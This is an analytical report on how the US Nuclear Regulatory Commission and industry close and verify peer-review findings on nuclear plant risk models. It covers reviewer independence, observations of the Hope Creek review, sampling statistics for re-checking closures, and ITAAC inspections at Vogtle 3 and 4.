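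Team members must be independent of the model under review. They may be contractors, employees of other utilities, or "utility personnel", which seems to mean the company's own staff. They can also be the peer reviewers who raised the findings. So the procedure does not exclude the company's uninvolved employees, whose independence the NRC doubted in 2014. Whether they qualify depends on how strictly one reads the independence rules, which the NRC has written in more than one way.

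Under the main text of the April 2017 expectations, a reviewer must not have worked on the model, and may have a conflict of interest if their immediate supervisor did the analysis under review. The summary table also rules out reviewers whose colleagues worked on the model, a test few of the company's risk analysts could pass. The 2020 guide drops the restriction on colleagues and bars people only from reviewing the portions of the model that they or their supervisor worked on or supervised. An analyst who built the flood model could therefore help close a finding on the fire model. This is a real loosening, although the 2020 text is more careful about supervisors.

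NEI refers to the standard's qualifications for peer reviewers, while the NRC's 2017 text is more specific. Each reviewer needs expertise in the part of the model that the finding concerns and in the supporting requirement. Reviewers also need experience doing work, "not just reviewing" it, with the specific methods that the company used in its repair. They must know the plant's main design features and how it operates. For designs that have not yet run, the staff accept people who know similar types of plant.

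The staff did not explain why they insist on hands-on experience, but it is probably because someone who has built a fire model knows which shortcuts are tempting and what they look like in the finished files. Someone who has only read other people's models may accept a tidy explanation of a repair that an experienced analyst would question. However, the stricter this requirement is, the harder it is to find reviewers with no stake in the outcome. Qualified reviewers were already scarce, and those who have used a specialised method may well work for the firm that sells it or for a plant that depends on it.

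### What the reviewers check

During the visit, the team has access to the model and the people who maintain it, and can inspect the plant if that would help confirm a repair. The two reviewers assigned to a finding first read the original peer-review report and the supporting requirement, so they understand the finding before they hear the company's response.

NRC staff want the resolution to be "applicable", "defensible" and "complete". An applicable resolution addresses both the problem that the peer reviewers described and the supporting requirement itself. These can differ because a peer-review team might cite a single missing calculation as an example of a general weakness. A company that supplies only that calculation may still not meet the requirement, so the closure reviewers check that the model now meets it at Capability Category II.

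The reviewers also check the assumptions behind the repair, and the finding stays open if they judge any of them inappropriate. They check that the company has applied its methods correctly and has put the repair into the working model, not just into a reply to the finding. They also check that the model matches the plant as built and operated, since a technically sound repair can still describe equipment or procedures that the plant no longer has.

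If the finding concerned an error, NEI has the team sample the rest of the model to see whether the company fixed the same error everywhere. This is one of the most useful instructions in the procedure, because peer reviewers also work by sampling and may have caught only one of several instances. But NEI sets no sample size and no rule for what to do if the sample turns up another error. Presumably the finding stays open, but the team has to decide how much further to look.

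The two reviewers make the first judgement, and then the team members present that day discuss the finding and reach a consensus. Reviewers whom the team needs for only a few findings can take part by phone or video. The final report, which the company keeps, should record any dissenting views. NEI doesn't explain how a finding can close by consensus when somebody dissents.

### The decision rules

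Taken together, NEI's text and the NRC's expectations come down to a short decision tree for each finding:

1. **Is the repair an upgrade, or does it use a new method?** If so, the finding cannot close without a new peer review of the change. The team can do a focused-scope review on the spot if it has the time and expertise. Otherwise, it marks the finding "Not Reviewed" and recommends a peer review later.
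2. **If not, was the original fault only in the documentation?** It was if the original peer reviewers could tell that the analysis met the requirement and merely found the write-up lacking. The finding closes once the document is complete.
3. **If the fault was technical as well, has the company repaired both the analysis and the documentation?** If it has, and the repair passes the checks on requirements, assumptions and plant, the finding closes. If only paperwork remains, the finding is "partially closed". If the analysis still falls short, it stays open.
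4. **Did the company finish the remaining work before the team issued its final report?** If so, the team looks at the work again and can still close the finding. Once the report is out, an unfinished finding has to wait for another review.

The second rule comes from the NRC. NEI's closure text requires complete documentation, but it does not require the team to check whether a supposed documentation fault hides a missing analysis. The NRC had earlier complained about this problem at plants that answered findings with "documentation only". The test depends on what the original reviewers were able to establish, so a company can't pass it just by writing a good document now.

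The fourth rule is practical, because missing documentation alone should not require a second visit. NEI's main example is a partially closed finding with only documentation left. The NRC's wording is broader and covers any "remaining deficiencies", so a company could also complete a technical repair before the team finishes its report. NEI partly makes up for this by requiring the company to formally put the new documentation into its official model, and the team to review the repair again and hold a separate consensus session. Neither text limits how long this period can last, so a team that is slow to write its report gives the company more time to get findings closed.

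### An invented finding

Suppose peer reviewers visit the made-up plant described earlier, where two backup pumps protect against a broken pipe. They notice that the analysts treat the pumps as if they could only fail independently. Under a supporting requirement, simplified here, analysts must include failures with a shared cause, so the reviewers write a finding.

The company adds a shared failure with a probability of one in a thousand, taken from general industry data. As before, this raises the estimated frequency of losing cooling about tenfold, to roughly once in a million years. The company describes the repair as maintenance because its model already uses the same calculation for the emergency diesel generators. It sends the package to the assessment team two weeks before the visit.

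The two assigned reviewers begin with that classification. Earlier peer reviewers have examined the method, and no new requirements apply. After discussion, the reviewers decide that moving from generators to pumps is not a different context, because the calculation and the kind of data are the same. If a company engineer had invented a new way to estimate shared failures, the reviewers would have stopped here and left the finding open.

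Next, they consider whether the fault was only in the documentation. It wasn't, because the shared failure was missing from the model. (If the original reviewers had seen a sound calculation in the company's files and found it missing only from the written report, the company could have closed the finding by completing the report.)

The reviewers then question the one-in-a-thousand figure because the plant's maintenance procedures show that the same crew services both pumps on the same day, so one mistake could easily affect both. The company had assumed its practice was typical of the industry. It raises the probability to two in a thousand, which increases the estimated frequency to about once in 500,000 years. The reviewers also sample other pairs of pumps in the model and find one that the analysts still treat as independent, so the finding remains open when the team leaves.

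Over the following weeks, the company corrects the other pair, searches the model for similar cases, and updates the model and its documentation. The reviewers examine the changes, and the team holds another consensus session by phone. The final report lists the finding as closed and describes what the company did after the visit and how the team confirmed it.

Two less curious reviewers could have closed this finding on the first day, because the company had added the missing failure, used a recognised source and documented its work. These reviewers asked about the maintenance crew because they knew that crews matter. No step in the procedure would have prompted them to ask.

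### What comes out of the review

The final report classifies each finding as closed, partially closed or open and gives the reasons. For applications to the NRC, a partially closed finding counts as open. The report also includes the team's view on whether each repair was an upgrade, what any remote reviewers did, and the team members' résumés. A company cannot treat a finding as closed in an application until the team has issued this report.

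The report stays with the company, and applications deal mainly with the findings that remain open. The 2020 guide requires more for these findings than the 2017 expectations did. The company has to justify each unresolved shortfall with a sensitivity study, which means rerunning the model with the doubtful item changed to see whether the accident sequences that matter to the request also change. It also has to identify upgrades to the model and submit the results of their peer reviews. Several passages make clear that the guide is not meant to bring back the paperwork that the procedure was supposed to remove, but one item in its list of documents, read alone, would bring back much of it. That item calls for a discussion of how the company resolved the peer-review findings relevant to its request, without separating closed findings from open ones.

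Under NEI's text, the company also does not have to show closed findings to later peer reviewers. This seems riskier than leaving the findings out of applications, because a new peer-review team is better able than NRC licensing staff to notice a bad repair. A full review would test the same requirement again, but without the reviewers knowing that a previous team had found a problem there.

### Differences and loose ends

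NEI's text and the NRC's expectations agree on the main steps but differ on several details of what the team checks and records:

| Matter | NEI's text in Anderson's 2018 draft | NRC staff expectations, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors elsewhere in the model | The team checks a sample | The team checks that the company has put the repair into the model |
| New problems that the team notices | The report includes significant ones unrelated to the findings | The report includes any new deficiency |
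| Findings that stay open | The team may recommend how to close them | The team assesses how much they matter to the model and its results |
| Uses of the model | No instruction | The team records whether a repair holds in general or only for a particular application |

The most damaging omission is the team's assessment of how much open findings matter. Without it, the only assessment comes from the company, which wants its request approved. Leaving out the uses of the model is easier to justify. In another margin comment on the 2018 draft, the NRC wrote that peer reviews had "rightly avoided" questions about applications, because reviewers do not know what the company will later ask for. Closure teams do not know either, and it is hard to see how they could certify a repair for uses that nobody has proposed yet.

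Both texts are weakest on new problems. If the team notices a serious fault unrelated to the findings on its list, it tells the company and puts the fault in the report, but the fault does not become a finding. The company is supposed to follow it up through its normal process for maintaining the model. Under NEI's manual, companies should give priority to changes that would affect decisions based on the model, and otherwise update it every one to three years. Until then, the fault does not appear on the list of open findings that the company discusses with the NRC. NRC staff accepted this in 2017, probably because companies would be slow to invite a team that might leave them with more findings than they started with. As a result, the team can record a fault without anyone outside the company having to confirm the repair.

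NRC staff and industry representatives also disagreed about which edition of the standard a repair has to meet. Under the draft, the team judges each finding against "the appropriate" supporting requirements, in a sentence that names no edition. *Summary of July 19, 2019, Public Meeting with Nuclear Energy Institute* (Miller, 2019) records that NRC staff thought the guidance called for the 2009 edition, but had seen teams close findings against the older editions the original reviewers had used. Industry representatives replied that the guidance allowed this and that it was the most workable approach. The staff did not forbid it, but warned that a company relying on any edition before 2009 would have to provide extra justification in its applications. NEI and the pressurised-water owners' group accepted that companies would have to do additional evaluations.

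Both positions are defensible. The original complaint only makes sense against the requirement the reviewers were using, but the NRC needs to know whether the model meets the edition it has endorsed. "Closed" can therefore mean that a repair satisfies a requirement that has since changed, and a reader of the final report has to check the edition before relying on the word. The meeting ended without a regulatory decision on this question.

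## What regulators learned by watching closure reviews

NRC staff sat in on closure reviews and found that teams were closing findings against old editions of the standard. An observation visit can take as little as two analysts for a week, far less than the agency would need to review the repairs itself. It also lets the analysts see how a team reaches its decisions, which someone who reads only the final report has to take on trust.

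### What observers do

Rosenberg's report on Hope Creek, a nuclear plant in New Jersey, describes one visit in detail. Two risk analysts from the NRC division that assesses risk models, Candace de Messieres and Jonathan Evans, observed a closure review of the plant's fire model from 17 to 21 September 2018. They had no part in the decisions, but they questioned the utility about its choice of reviewers, commented on what would happen if a supporting document changed after a closure, and noted that the team had left out part of the NRC's guidance.

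Three weeks later, Rosenberg sent the division head a public memorandum with 13 numbered observations. Rosenberg did not grade the review or ask the plant to respond.

NEI's closure text gives NRC observers no role, so what they may say seems to depend on what the others in the room will accept. NEI's peer-review manuals use "observer" to mean a trainee, who can join the team partway through a review if it "becomes apparent" that they are qualified and the utility and team leader agree. An NRC commenter asked in the margin of Anderson's 2018 draft to whom this would become apparent, and expected someone to rewrite the trainee's résumé afterwards, as had happened the few times anyone questioned a reviewer's qualifications. NEI kept the option in its 2020 manual for advanced reactors, but required the review report to record each case. If people can rewrite résumés in response to questions,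 the résumés in a final report are weak evidence about the team, and regulators have more reason to watch the team work.

### The first visits

NRC staff observed all three of the industry's pilot closure reviews, according to the NRC's October 2017 slides, *Risk Informed Steering Committee Public Meeting*. The staff recorded their early observations in memoranda dated 1 May 2017 and 6 September 2018. Rosenberg names four areas of concern from them: whether teams correctly distinguish upgrades from maintenance, whether team members are independent, how the members interact, and whether they go back to the supporting requirements behind each finding.

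At the public meeting in September 2017, NEI gave its own presentation on the NRC's observation of the process. Less than two weeks later, the NRC described the two sides as "aligned".

By then, eight licence requests relied on closure reviews, and the staff had audited one of them. They decided which requests to audit based on what the company had written in each one. So unless several of the eight came from the pilot plants, the staff were accepting most of these closures without having observed or audited the reviews behind them. In the slides, presented five months after acceptance, the staff also said that no "further additional oversight of this item" was warranted. They probably meant that the steering committee they were addressing could stop tracking the subject, since the same slide includes their plan to observe another review.

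The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2018) lists another meeting with NEI for 10 May 2018, on the staff's observations "and documentation thereof". The industry evidently cared about how the NRC wrote up its visits as well as what the staff saw, likely in part because a memorandum like Rosenberg's is public and names the plant and the contractor.

These memoranda are also among the few documents about closure reviews that outsiders can read, because the companies keep the final reports. The person who left a voicemail after the 2017 meeting said the process did not seem rigorous, but neither the caller nor anyone who disagreed had much chance to check that impression against a completed review.

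### Seventy-six findings in a week

Peer reviewers examined Hope Creek's fire model in 2010. In 2018 the utility gave the closure team every finding from that review, along with the affected requirements, its account of each repair, and its opinion on whether each was maintenance or an upgrade. The team's six members were all contractors, most of them from Jensen Hughes, an engineering consulting firm. They met at the firm's office in West Chester, Pennsylvania, and also carried out a focused-scope peer review of the model's upgrades that week.

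At the exit meeting, the team presented preliminary results, which Rosenberg recorded:

| Result | Findings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 18 | The team accepted the repair |
| Closed as superseded | 33 | The new peer review replaced the finding |
| Open | 16 | The repair was not yet good enough |
| Partly resolved | 9 | Some work remained, in some cases only documentation |

Excluding superseded findings, the team judged 43 repairs and accepted only 18, or about 42%. The final acceptance rate was probably higher, because the utility had roughly four weeks to supply what was missing before the team met again remotely. Rosenberg's memorandum came out before that period ended, so it doesn't show how many of the other 25 findings eventually closed.

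With no deadline in the procedure, the team and the utility simply agreed to follow the timing of earlier reviews.

### Upgrades and the shortage of time

The 33 superseded findings reflect how much the model had changed. The peer review covered the analysis of operator errors, fires that force operators to abandon the control room, and changes in fire-modelling methods. Fire modelling was developing quickly in those years, which probably explains why there were more upgrades than expected.

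At Hope Creek the utility identified many upgrades itself, and the team generally agreed. Perhaps the utility had less reason than usual to classify a repair as maintenance, since it had arranged a peer review for that week anyway. The NRC would worry more about a utility that wrongly classified an upgrade as maintenance. The observers saw the team discuss the utility's classifications and give reasons for its own, but Rosenberg mentions no case in which the team overruled a claim of maintenance.

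The NRC observers confirmed that the team was still considering the technical basis of the superseded findings, so a bad repair was less likely to be accepted. However, the peer review also raised new findings, which this team was not allowed to close. Rosenberg does not say how many, so it's unclear whether the utility ended the week with fewer open findings than it started with.

The team had the right size and skills for both jobs but struggled to finish them in the time available. Even without the peer review, 76 findings in five days is about 15 a day. If the whole team discussed each one for ten minutes, the discussions alone would take almost 13 hours.

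Some pairs of reviewers saved time by splitting their findings at first, while others worked together throughout. Splitting is reasonable if the second reviewer later looks at the evidence and not just at the first reviewer's conclusion. The observers thought the whole team collaborated more than other teams they had seen. Members commented on findings that weren't assigned to them. They settled their differences by talking further or by asking the utility, and nobody recorded a dissent.

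The review team did not visit the plant. Several findings depended on where equipment was or how the plant was built, and for those the utility supplied a detailed photographic and mapping tool. The observers judged the tool adequate for answering the team's questions, but they were in the same office as the team and could not check whether the pictures still matched the plant.

### The clarifications

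The NRC endorses the ASME/ANS standard with clarifications that change or sharpen the wording of particular requirements, so a model can meet the printed standard and still fall short of what the NRC accepts. The observers noted that the team had sometimes left out the clarifications, both when assessing repairs and when assessing the model in the peer review. After that, the team considered them explicitly in its consensus sessions.

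The most useful result of the visit may be that six qualified people, working under an accepted procedure, were found to have been using an incomplete version of the requirements. NEI's text may have contributed to this. Its peer-review manual calls for a team familiar with Regulatory Guide 1.200, which contains the clarifications, but its closure instructions refer reviewers only to the standard.

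Another problem was deciding when a document is finished. Several findings were waiting only for updated documentation, and it wasn't clear whether a document that lacked only signatures counted as incomplete. The team said it could record the basis for closing a finding once it had confirmed that the content was right. The NRC staff commented that if the utility then changed a document that supported a closure, the finding would remain open and the utility should include it in its licence requests. That rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because after the review only an audit would reveal that a document no longer matches the version the team read.

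### One contractor on both sides

Jensen Hughes had also supplied most of the people who represented the utility during the review. The NRC observers asked how the utility had chosen the reviewers and confirmed that they met the standard's definition of independence. The utility replied that it had chosen them carefully and made sure that none had worked on its model before.

Rosenberg records no objection to this answer, but whether it is good enough depends on which part of the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Expectations* (2017) one applies. The main text bars reviewers who worked on the model, and the utility said none had. The summary table also bars reviewers whose colleagues worked on it. The team would fail that test if the Jensen Hughes staff on the utility's side helped build the model, which seems likely, though Rosenberg does not say so.

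NEI's peer-review manual is much more permissive. It calls for a "reasonable and practicable interpretation" of independence, which lets a utility use reviewers who are currently doing other contract work for it. Only having worked on the model automatically disqualifies a reviewer, and the utility has the final say on who joins the team.

Because qualified reviewers are scarce, a firm with many fire specialists will often have staff on both sides of a review, and its reviewers may go easy on co-workers or a shared client. The Hope Creek results don't suggest that this happened there, since more than half of the repairs the reviewers judged were still unfinished at the end of the week. But two NRC analysts were present, so a firm that wanted to look independent had a strong reason to be strict that week.

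### Two reviews in one

In July 2019, NRC staff told NEI that they had seen teams mingling closure reviews with focused-scope peer reviews. Miller records that the industry representatives agreed the two are separate but explained that the industry saw no need for separate reports, which made the reviews hard to tell apart during the work. The staff accepted that a single report may be enough if a reader can trace how reviewers raised and resolved each issue.

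The distinction matters when a reviewer notices a new fault, because the fault becomes a finding only in a peer review. If the same people do both reviews in the same room, it may not be obvious which rule applies.

The observers at Hope Creek had written that doing the two together "appeared to work well". Both comments can be true, because the arrangement suits the reviewers but makes the result harder for others to follow.

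The dispute over editions, which came up at the same meeting, did not affect Hope Creek because its 2010 peer reviewers had used the 2009 edition. The utility later assessed its model against a 2013 edition that the NRC had not endorsed, but the closure team did not rely on that assessment. For plants with older reviews, the two sides still read the procedure differently two years after the NRC had accepted it. Observers' visits had revealed the disagreement, but the observers had no power to settle it.

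### How much a visit proves

Watching a review is a good way to learn whether a team follows the rules, and it revealed the missing clarifications, the old editions and the mingled reviews. The final reports would have revealed some of these problems, but probably not the missing clarifications. Hope Creek's final report would presumably show that the team considered the clarifications, but not that it started doing so during the visit.

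The same episode shows how visits can mislead. By pointing out the problem, the observers improved this review and made it less like the reviews nobody observed. They learned that one team used the clarifications after a reminder, but not whether a team that had met a month earlier without NRC staff had made the same mistake, as it easily could have. Teams that expect observers may also prepare more carefully or argue longer before closing a doubtful finding.

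One could estimate this effect by comparing how many findings teams close for similar models with and without observers. The NRC doesn't seem to have published such a comparison, although companies hold the necessary reports and the agency can audit them.

A handful of visits can also miss a fairly common problem. Suppose one team in ten makes a serious mistake that an observer would notice. If the NRC observes four teams picked at random, it has about a 66% chance of seeing no such mistake.

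In the 13 Hope Creek observations, the staff gave no opinion on whether a particular repair justified closing the finding. They confirmed that reviewers looked at the requirements, discussed each finding and gave their reasons, but a team can do all of that and still be wrong. In the invented case of the two backup pumps, less curious reviewers could have followed every step and closed the finding on the first day, and an observer checking the steps would have seen nothing wrong. An observer who knew to ask about the maintenance crew could have caught the error, but would then have been acting as a third reviewer.

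An observer of a closure review mostly sees what the reviewers discuss, so someone has to examine the repaired models separately to find out whether the closures are right. People who have studied a model themselves can notice what the reviewers missed. The NRC once did something similar for peer review, in a pilot programme where a team of its staff and contractors examined the model documentation, peer-review results and self-assessments of five plants, partly to learn how well peer review identifies weaknesses.

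Observing a review also gives the regulator some responsibility for the result, because NRC staff who comment on missing clarifications or changed documents are interpreting the procedure on the spot. Their comments help the team, but if auditors later question one of those closures, the utility can reply that two NRC analysts sat through the review and did not object. This may be why Rosenberg's observations mostly describe the reviews and seldom judge them.

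### Models after closure

A closure applies to the version of the model that the team reviewed. Plants replace equipment and rewrite procedures, and new failures add to the data, so the model gradually stops matching the plant. Peer reviewers examine the company's process for keeping its model current, but Anderson's draft describes a peer review as a "one-time" evaluation.

After the reviewers leave, it is up to the company to do this upkeep, which the industry calls configuration control. The NRC's routine inspections of operating reactors did not cover it, so the agency set up a working group in January 2021. *Summary of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Observations* (Zoulis, 2023) describes what the group did.

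The gap mattered because some approvals now let a company make decisions with its model for years without applying again, whereas NRC staff can ask about the model before they decide on a one-off change. The group looked at four programmes that work under such approvals. They cover how often a plant tests its equipment, how long equipment may stay out of service, which equipment gets the strictest treatment, and how the plant protects against fire. All eight plants the group visited had the first programme, and five had the second.

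These programmes require companies to keep their models accurate. Under the equipment-sorting rule, for example, a company must review plant changes and update the model as appropriate at least once every two refuelling outages. The working group wanted to see whether companies did this in practice.

The visits were voluntary, and the NRC arranged them with NEI. Four NRC staff members, including risk analysts from headquarters and the regional offices, typically spent a week with each company. The visits were not inspections. The staff passed on possible problems as observations for the company to evaluate, and they avoided reviewing the technical quality of the models because that would repeat the peer reviews. They also held three public workshops between February 2022 and March 2023.

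All eight plants had procedures that met the intent of the standard, and Zoulis concludes that the companies were generally maintaining their models well enough to support their programmes. Engineering changes had the clearest route into the models because a checklist prompted engineers planning a modification to involve the risk analysts. Information about operations, maintenance and problems at other plants reached the analysts less formally, through personal relationships, owners' group meetings and their own experience. This informal approach can work well but becomes less reliable when an experienced analyst retires.

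Companies checked which supporting requirements were involved when they responded to peer-review findings, but it was "not apparent" to the NRC staff that they did the same when they changed the model for other reasons. A company may therefore repair a fault carefully because outsiders will look at the repair, and later undo it with a routine change that nobody compares with the requirement.

### Where models and plants diverged

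Zoulis describes five sets of observations. In one, a company had modified a room that houses one of its auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply cooling water when the normal source fails. Because of the change, a major flood in the turbine building could threaten both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps. The motor-driven pumps depended on valves in the floor drains to keep the water out, but the flood model did not include the chance that these valves would fail to close. The company had logged the vulnerability, then closed the entry by referring to another entry about the modification. It argued that a large flood combined with a valve failure was unlikely, and that flood analyses don't usually model the failure of a barrier.

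The company may well be right about the probability, but the log entry shows that a company can close an item in its own records without anyone changing the model.

Another plant had installed two extra diesel generators. Their controller would not connect them to the plant unless both were running, but the model assumed that one was enough. To use only one, operators would have to override the controller and take further steps. The model did not include the chance that the operators or the controller would fail, which would tend to make the calculated risk too low.

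The staff also compared this plant's failure data with an industry database and the plant's maintenance records. For the extra generators, the company's data notebook listed no failures, but the database listed one. For the main emergency diesel generators, the notebook listed two failures, but the maintenance records for the same period showed six.

Some of the six failures may not belong in a risk model, because maintenance records and the model define some failures differently. But the company had no written reason for leaving them out. If it had estimated the failure rate only from its own record, leaving them out would have changed the estimate by a factor of three. Analysts generally combine plant data with industry-wide data, which would reduce the error.

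An observer at a closure review would probably have missed this discrepancy. The reviewers could have discussed the notebook thoroughly and still agreed that the calculation was correct. The discrepancy appeared only when someone compared the notebook with a source that the company's risk analysts had not written.

Two other observations concern changes that the companies' processes weren't set up to notice. One company didn't review its risk model after replacing a valve because the new valve was identical, although it classed the valve as critical and had no documented reason for leaving one of the valve's failures out of the model. Another had never evaluated, for its risk model, a weakness in plants' electrical supplies that the NRC had warned the whole industry about in 2012. The industry had dealt with that weakness through separate guidance from NEI, but companies that followed the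 guidance still had to consider the weakness in their risk models.

In the last case, a company had simply not updated its failure data since 2016. It said its staff had been busy setting up the completion-time and equipment-sorting programmes, and it argued that such updates usually make little difference. Both programmes depend on the model, so staff had put off updating the model while they worked on applying it.

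These cases don't show how common such problems are. The companies had agreed to the visits, which may have favoured better-run plants, while the staff chose to look at the equipment that matters most to risk. Still, the staff needed only a week at each plant to find the problems, without re-examining the technical quality of the models. The companies entered almost all of the issues in their corrective action programs, their internal systems for recording and fixing problems, and Zoulis describes no NRC check on the results.

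In the June 2023 report, the staff recommended guidance for inspectors, who would put more effort into plants that use their models for more programmes. Inspectors would check how companies collect new information and how they handle maintenance and upgrades. The staff did not recommend that inspectors re-examine the closed findings or the repairs made to close them.

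## Checking a sample of closed items

The NRC staff who visited eight plants to see how companies keep their risk models current did not reopen any closed findings. Reopening all of them would defeat the purpose of a closure procedure, but a regulator can review a sample itself and use the results to judge the rest.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a company has closed N findings, B of them wrongly, and the regulator picks n of them at random to re-examine. The chance that it picks none of the wrong ones is

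C(N − B, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top counts the samples that contain only sound closures, and the bottom counts all possible samples.

At Hope Creek the team had closed 18 findings by the end of the week. Suppose, for illustration, that three of those closures were wrong and that the NRC re-examined five of the 18. The first one it picked would have a 15 in 18 chance of being sound, the second 14 in 17, and so on. Multiplying the five fractions gives a 35% chance that the NRC would miss all three wrong closures. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, it would need to re-examine 11 of the 18. If only one closure were wrong, re-examining 17 would give just under a 95% chance of catching it.

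The regulator doesn't know B and has to infer it from the sample. If it checks five of 18 closures and finds nothing wrong, it can rule out eight or more wrong closures with 95% confidence, because eight would produce a clean sample only 3% of the time. It can't rule out seven, which would be more than a third of the closures.

The calculation is simpler for large populations, because removing a few items barely changes the mix. If a fraction p of the closures is wrong, the chance that n random checks all come out clean is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a regulator that finds no failures in n checks can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This limit is 5% for 60 clean checks and 1% for 300. The rule overstates the limit for very small samples, giving 60% for five clean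 checks when the exact figure for a large population is 45%.

The number of checks a regulator needs depends on how low a failure rate it wants to rule out, and much less on how many closures there are. If exactly 5% of the closures are wrong, it needs this many random checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one:

| Closed items | Wrong closures | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 19 |
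| 100 | 5 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 |
| Very many | 5% | 59 |

One plant closes too few findings to sample efficiently, which is a good reason to pool closures from every plant. About 60 re-checks from that pool would give the NRC useful evidence about the procedure as a whole, but very little about any single plant. The NRC would have to draw the findings individually from the whole pool. Sixty findings from one or two closure reviews would be much weaker evidence, because the same few people closed them and may have repeated the same mistake.

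All of this assumes that the person doing the re-check always recognises a wrong closure. If they recognise only four in five, 60 clean checks put the failure rate below about 6% instead of 5%. That limit could be higher still for risk models, where two competent analysts can disagree about whether a repair is good enough.

The regulator also needs to decide in advance what it will do if a check fails. One wrong closure among five checked suggests that about a fifth of all closures are wrong, but as many as ten of the 18 could be. Correcting only that closure would ignore the likelihood that others are wrong too. The regulator could instead enlarge the sample or send all 18 back.

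### Random and risk-based selection

Inspectors usually choose the items where a mistake would do the most harm, or where they expect to find one, and seldom pick at random. With limited staff this makes sense, since a random sample might contain only minor findings, such as missing signatures. But a risk-based sample gives no simple estimate of the error rate among the unchecked items.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 closures concern major safety equipment. The regulator re-examines all 20 and finds four wrong. It now knows that 20% of these closures were wrong, but it can't assume the same rate for the other 80, because it didn't choose the 20 at random. If the other 80 are all sound, the overall rate is 4%. The other 80 could also have a higher error rate than the first 20 if the company took more care over the repairs it knew were important.

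The regulator can get both kinds of information by adding a random draw. Suppose it picks 20 of the remaining 80 items at random and finds one wrongly closed. Since it drew one in four, that failure stands for about four. Adding the four found in the first 20 gives a best estimate of eight wrong closures in the 100. The estimate is shaky because half of it rests on a single failure, but it covers every item.

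Another advantage of random selection is that the company can't predict which items the regulator will examine. A company that knew could put its best people on those items, and the results would make the whole set look better than it is.

### Certifying that a new reactor is finished

The NRC's oversight of new reactors combines an industry-written procedure with a large sample of inspections. Southern Nuclear built two reactors in Georgia, Vogtle 3 and 4, under combined licences. Each licence listed hundreds of items that the company had to complete before it could load fuel, each naming an inspection, test or analysis and the required result. The NRC calls these items ITAAC (inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria). The licence for Unit 4 began with 869. With the NRC's permission, the company merged some and dropped duplicates, which left 364 at the end of construction. Unit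 3 ended with 398.

The items being closed here are acceptance criteria, which are different from findings. An item starts out open because nobody has built that part of the plant yet, even if no reviewer has found anything wrong with it. Findings arise when NRC inspectors notice a fault along the way. The NRC will not accept an item as complete while a finding that affects it is open.

NEI wrote the procedure for certifying items, NEI 08-01, after discussions with the NRC in 2007 and 2008. The NRC first approved it in 2009 through Regulatory Guide 1.215, and approved a later edition in the guide's second revision, *Guidance for ITAAC Closure Under 10 CFR Part 52* (2015). As with the closure procedure for risk models, the NRC attached exceptions and additions. Most are small, such as using the item numbers in the plant's own licence. The most important concerns NEI's sample notices, which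 show companies how to report a completed item. The NRC warned that its approval did not mean every sample suited every plant, and that whether a notice contains enough information depends on the facts of each item.

For each item, the company sends the NRC a notice explaining how it did the work and why the result meets the criterion. According to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document* for Unit 4, a notice should allow someone familiar with the regulations and the engineering to follow the company's reasoning, and a bare statement that the test succeeded was not enough. The staff read every notice, rejected those with too little information, and made the company submit new ones.

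This is considerably more than the NRC does for closed findings on risk models, where the company keeps the report unless someone asks for it. The law is stricter for new reactors, because the NRC must find that all the criteria are met before one may operate. But reading the notices was still a check on paper, in which the reviewers compared the work described in each notice with the work the licence required. They left it to inspectors to find out whether the company had done that work properly.

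Documents could also fail to show that the company and the regulator disagreed about what an item meant. For an item on controlling the entry of people and vehicles, Southern Nuclear thought it only had to inspect how the barriers were arranged, but the NRC expected it to test that they worked. The company's early descriptions of its methods were too vague to reveal such differences, according to *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024), which reviews the NRC's experience at Vogtle and at an abandoned project in South Carolina. The differences were discovered only during inspections, and the company then did the tests.

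NRC inspectors also looked at the company's internal system for preparing the notices. Under an NRC inspection procedure, they are to consult the samples in NEI 08-01 for what an acceptable notice looks like. The industry's document therefore served as a guide for both the company and the inspectors.

Accepting an outside document caused a problem once construction was under way. When the staff and the company disagreed about what the guidance meant, a quick revision would have helped both. Nist and Lopez-Santiago report that revising a regulatory guide normally takes two years, but changes had to come within weeks or months to be useful. They recommend a faster way to endorse guidance for work that nobody has done before.

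### How the NRC chose its sample

The NRC inspected a sample of items. It used a structured method of comparing items with one another to rate how much assurance the staff would gain by inspecting each. This rating differs slightly from an item's importance, because inspecting an important item may reveal little if other inspections already cover the same work. The staff chose every item that scored at least 0.4. They also initially chose all items on security and emergency planning, all items on certain design criteria that the licence had left for later, and at least one item from each family of similar items.

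In February 2020 the staff revised the list, removing items with little risk and little inspection value, and some that repeated other inspections. For example, one item required a test of a motor-operated valve during construction, and another required the same test before operation. The final list covered about 147 items at Unit 3 (about 37%) and 138 at Unit 4 (about 38%).

The NRC considers these samples representative of all the items because the selection was diverse. This is reasonable if it means that inspectors saw every major kind of work, including welding, concrete, cables and testing. But the samples can't be used to estimate an error rate for all the items, because the NRC chose them for their inspection value. If it had drawn 147 of Unit 3's 398 items at random and found every certification correct, it could have said with 95% confidence that no more than six of the 398 were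 wrong.

The NRC also published the list of selected items on its website. Inspectors have to arrive while the work is visible, so they had to coordinate with the builder to some extent, but publishing the list let Southern Nuclear know which 37% of its items would get a closer look. The unlisted items may have received less care, and the inspection results for the listed ones can't rule that out.

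Nist and Lopez-Santiago instead criticise the list for being too rigid. The construction schedule often changed, so planned inspections were no longer available and inspectors spent time "chasing" the selected items. They recommend letting inspectors choose a representative sample in any area of construction instead of requiring them to inspect particular items. They also recommend choosing items by risk. These aims differ, and a future programme will have to decide how much weight to give each. Flexible selection would make it harder for a builder to predict where inspectors will go, but it could also lead inspectors to choose whatever work is convenient that week, which is neither random nor risk-based.

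### What the inspections found at Vogtle

| | Vogtle 3 | Vogtle 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Items at the end of construction | 398 | 364 |
| Share selected for inspection | About 37% | About 38% |
| Inspection findings | 121 | 45 |
| Findings that affected an item | 64 | 14 |
| Findings above the lowest significance level | 2 | 0 |

All 78 findings that affected items were "Green", the NRC's lowest level of significance. Before accepting an affected item as complete, the staff either inspected the correction or confirmed that the company was handling the problem without undermining the certification.

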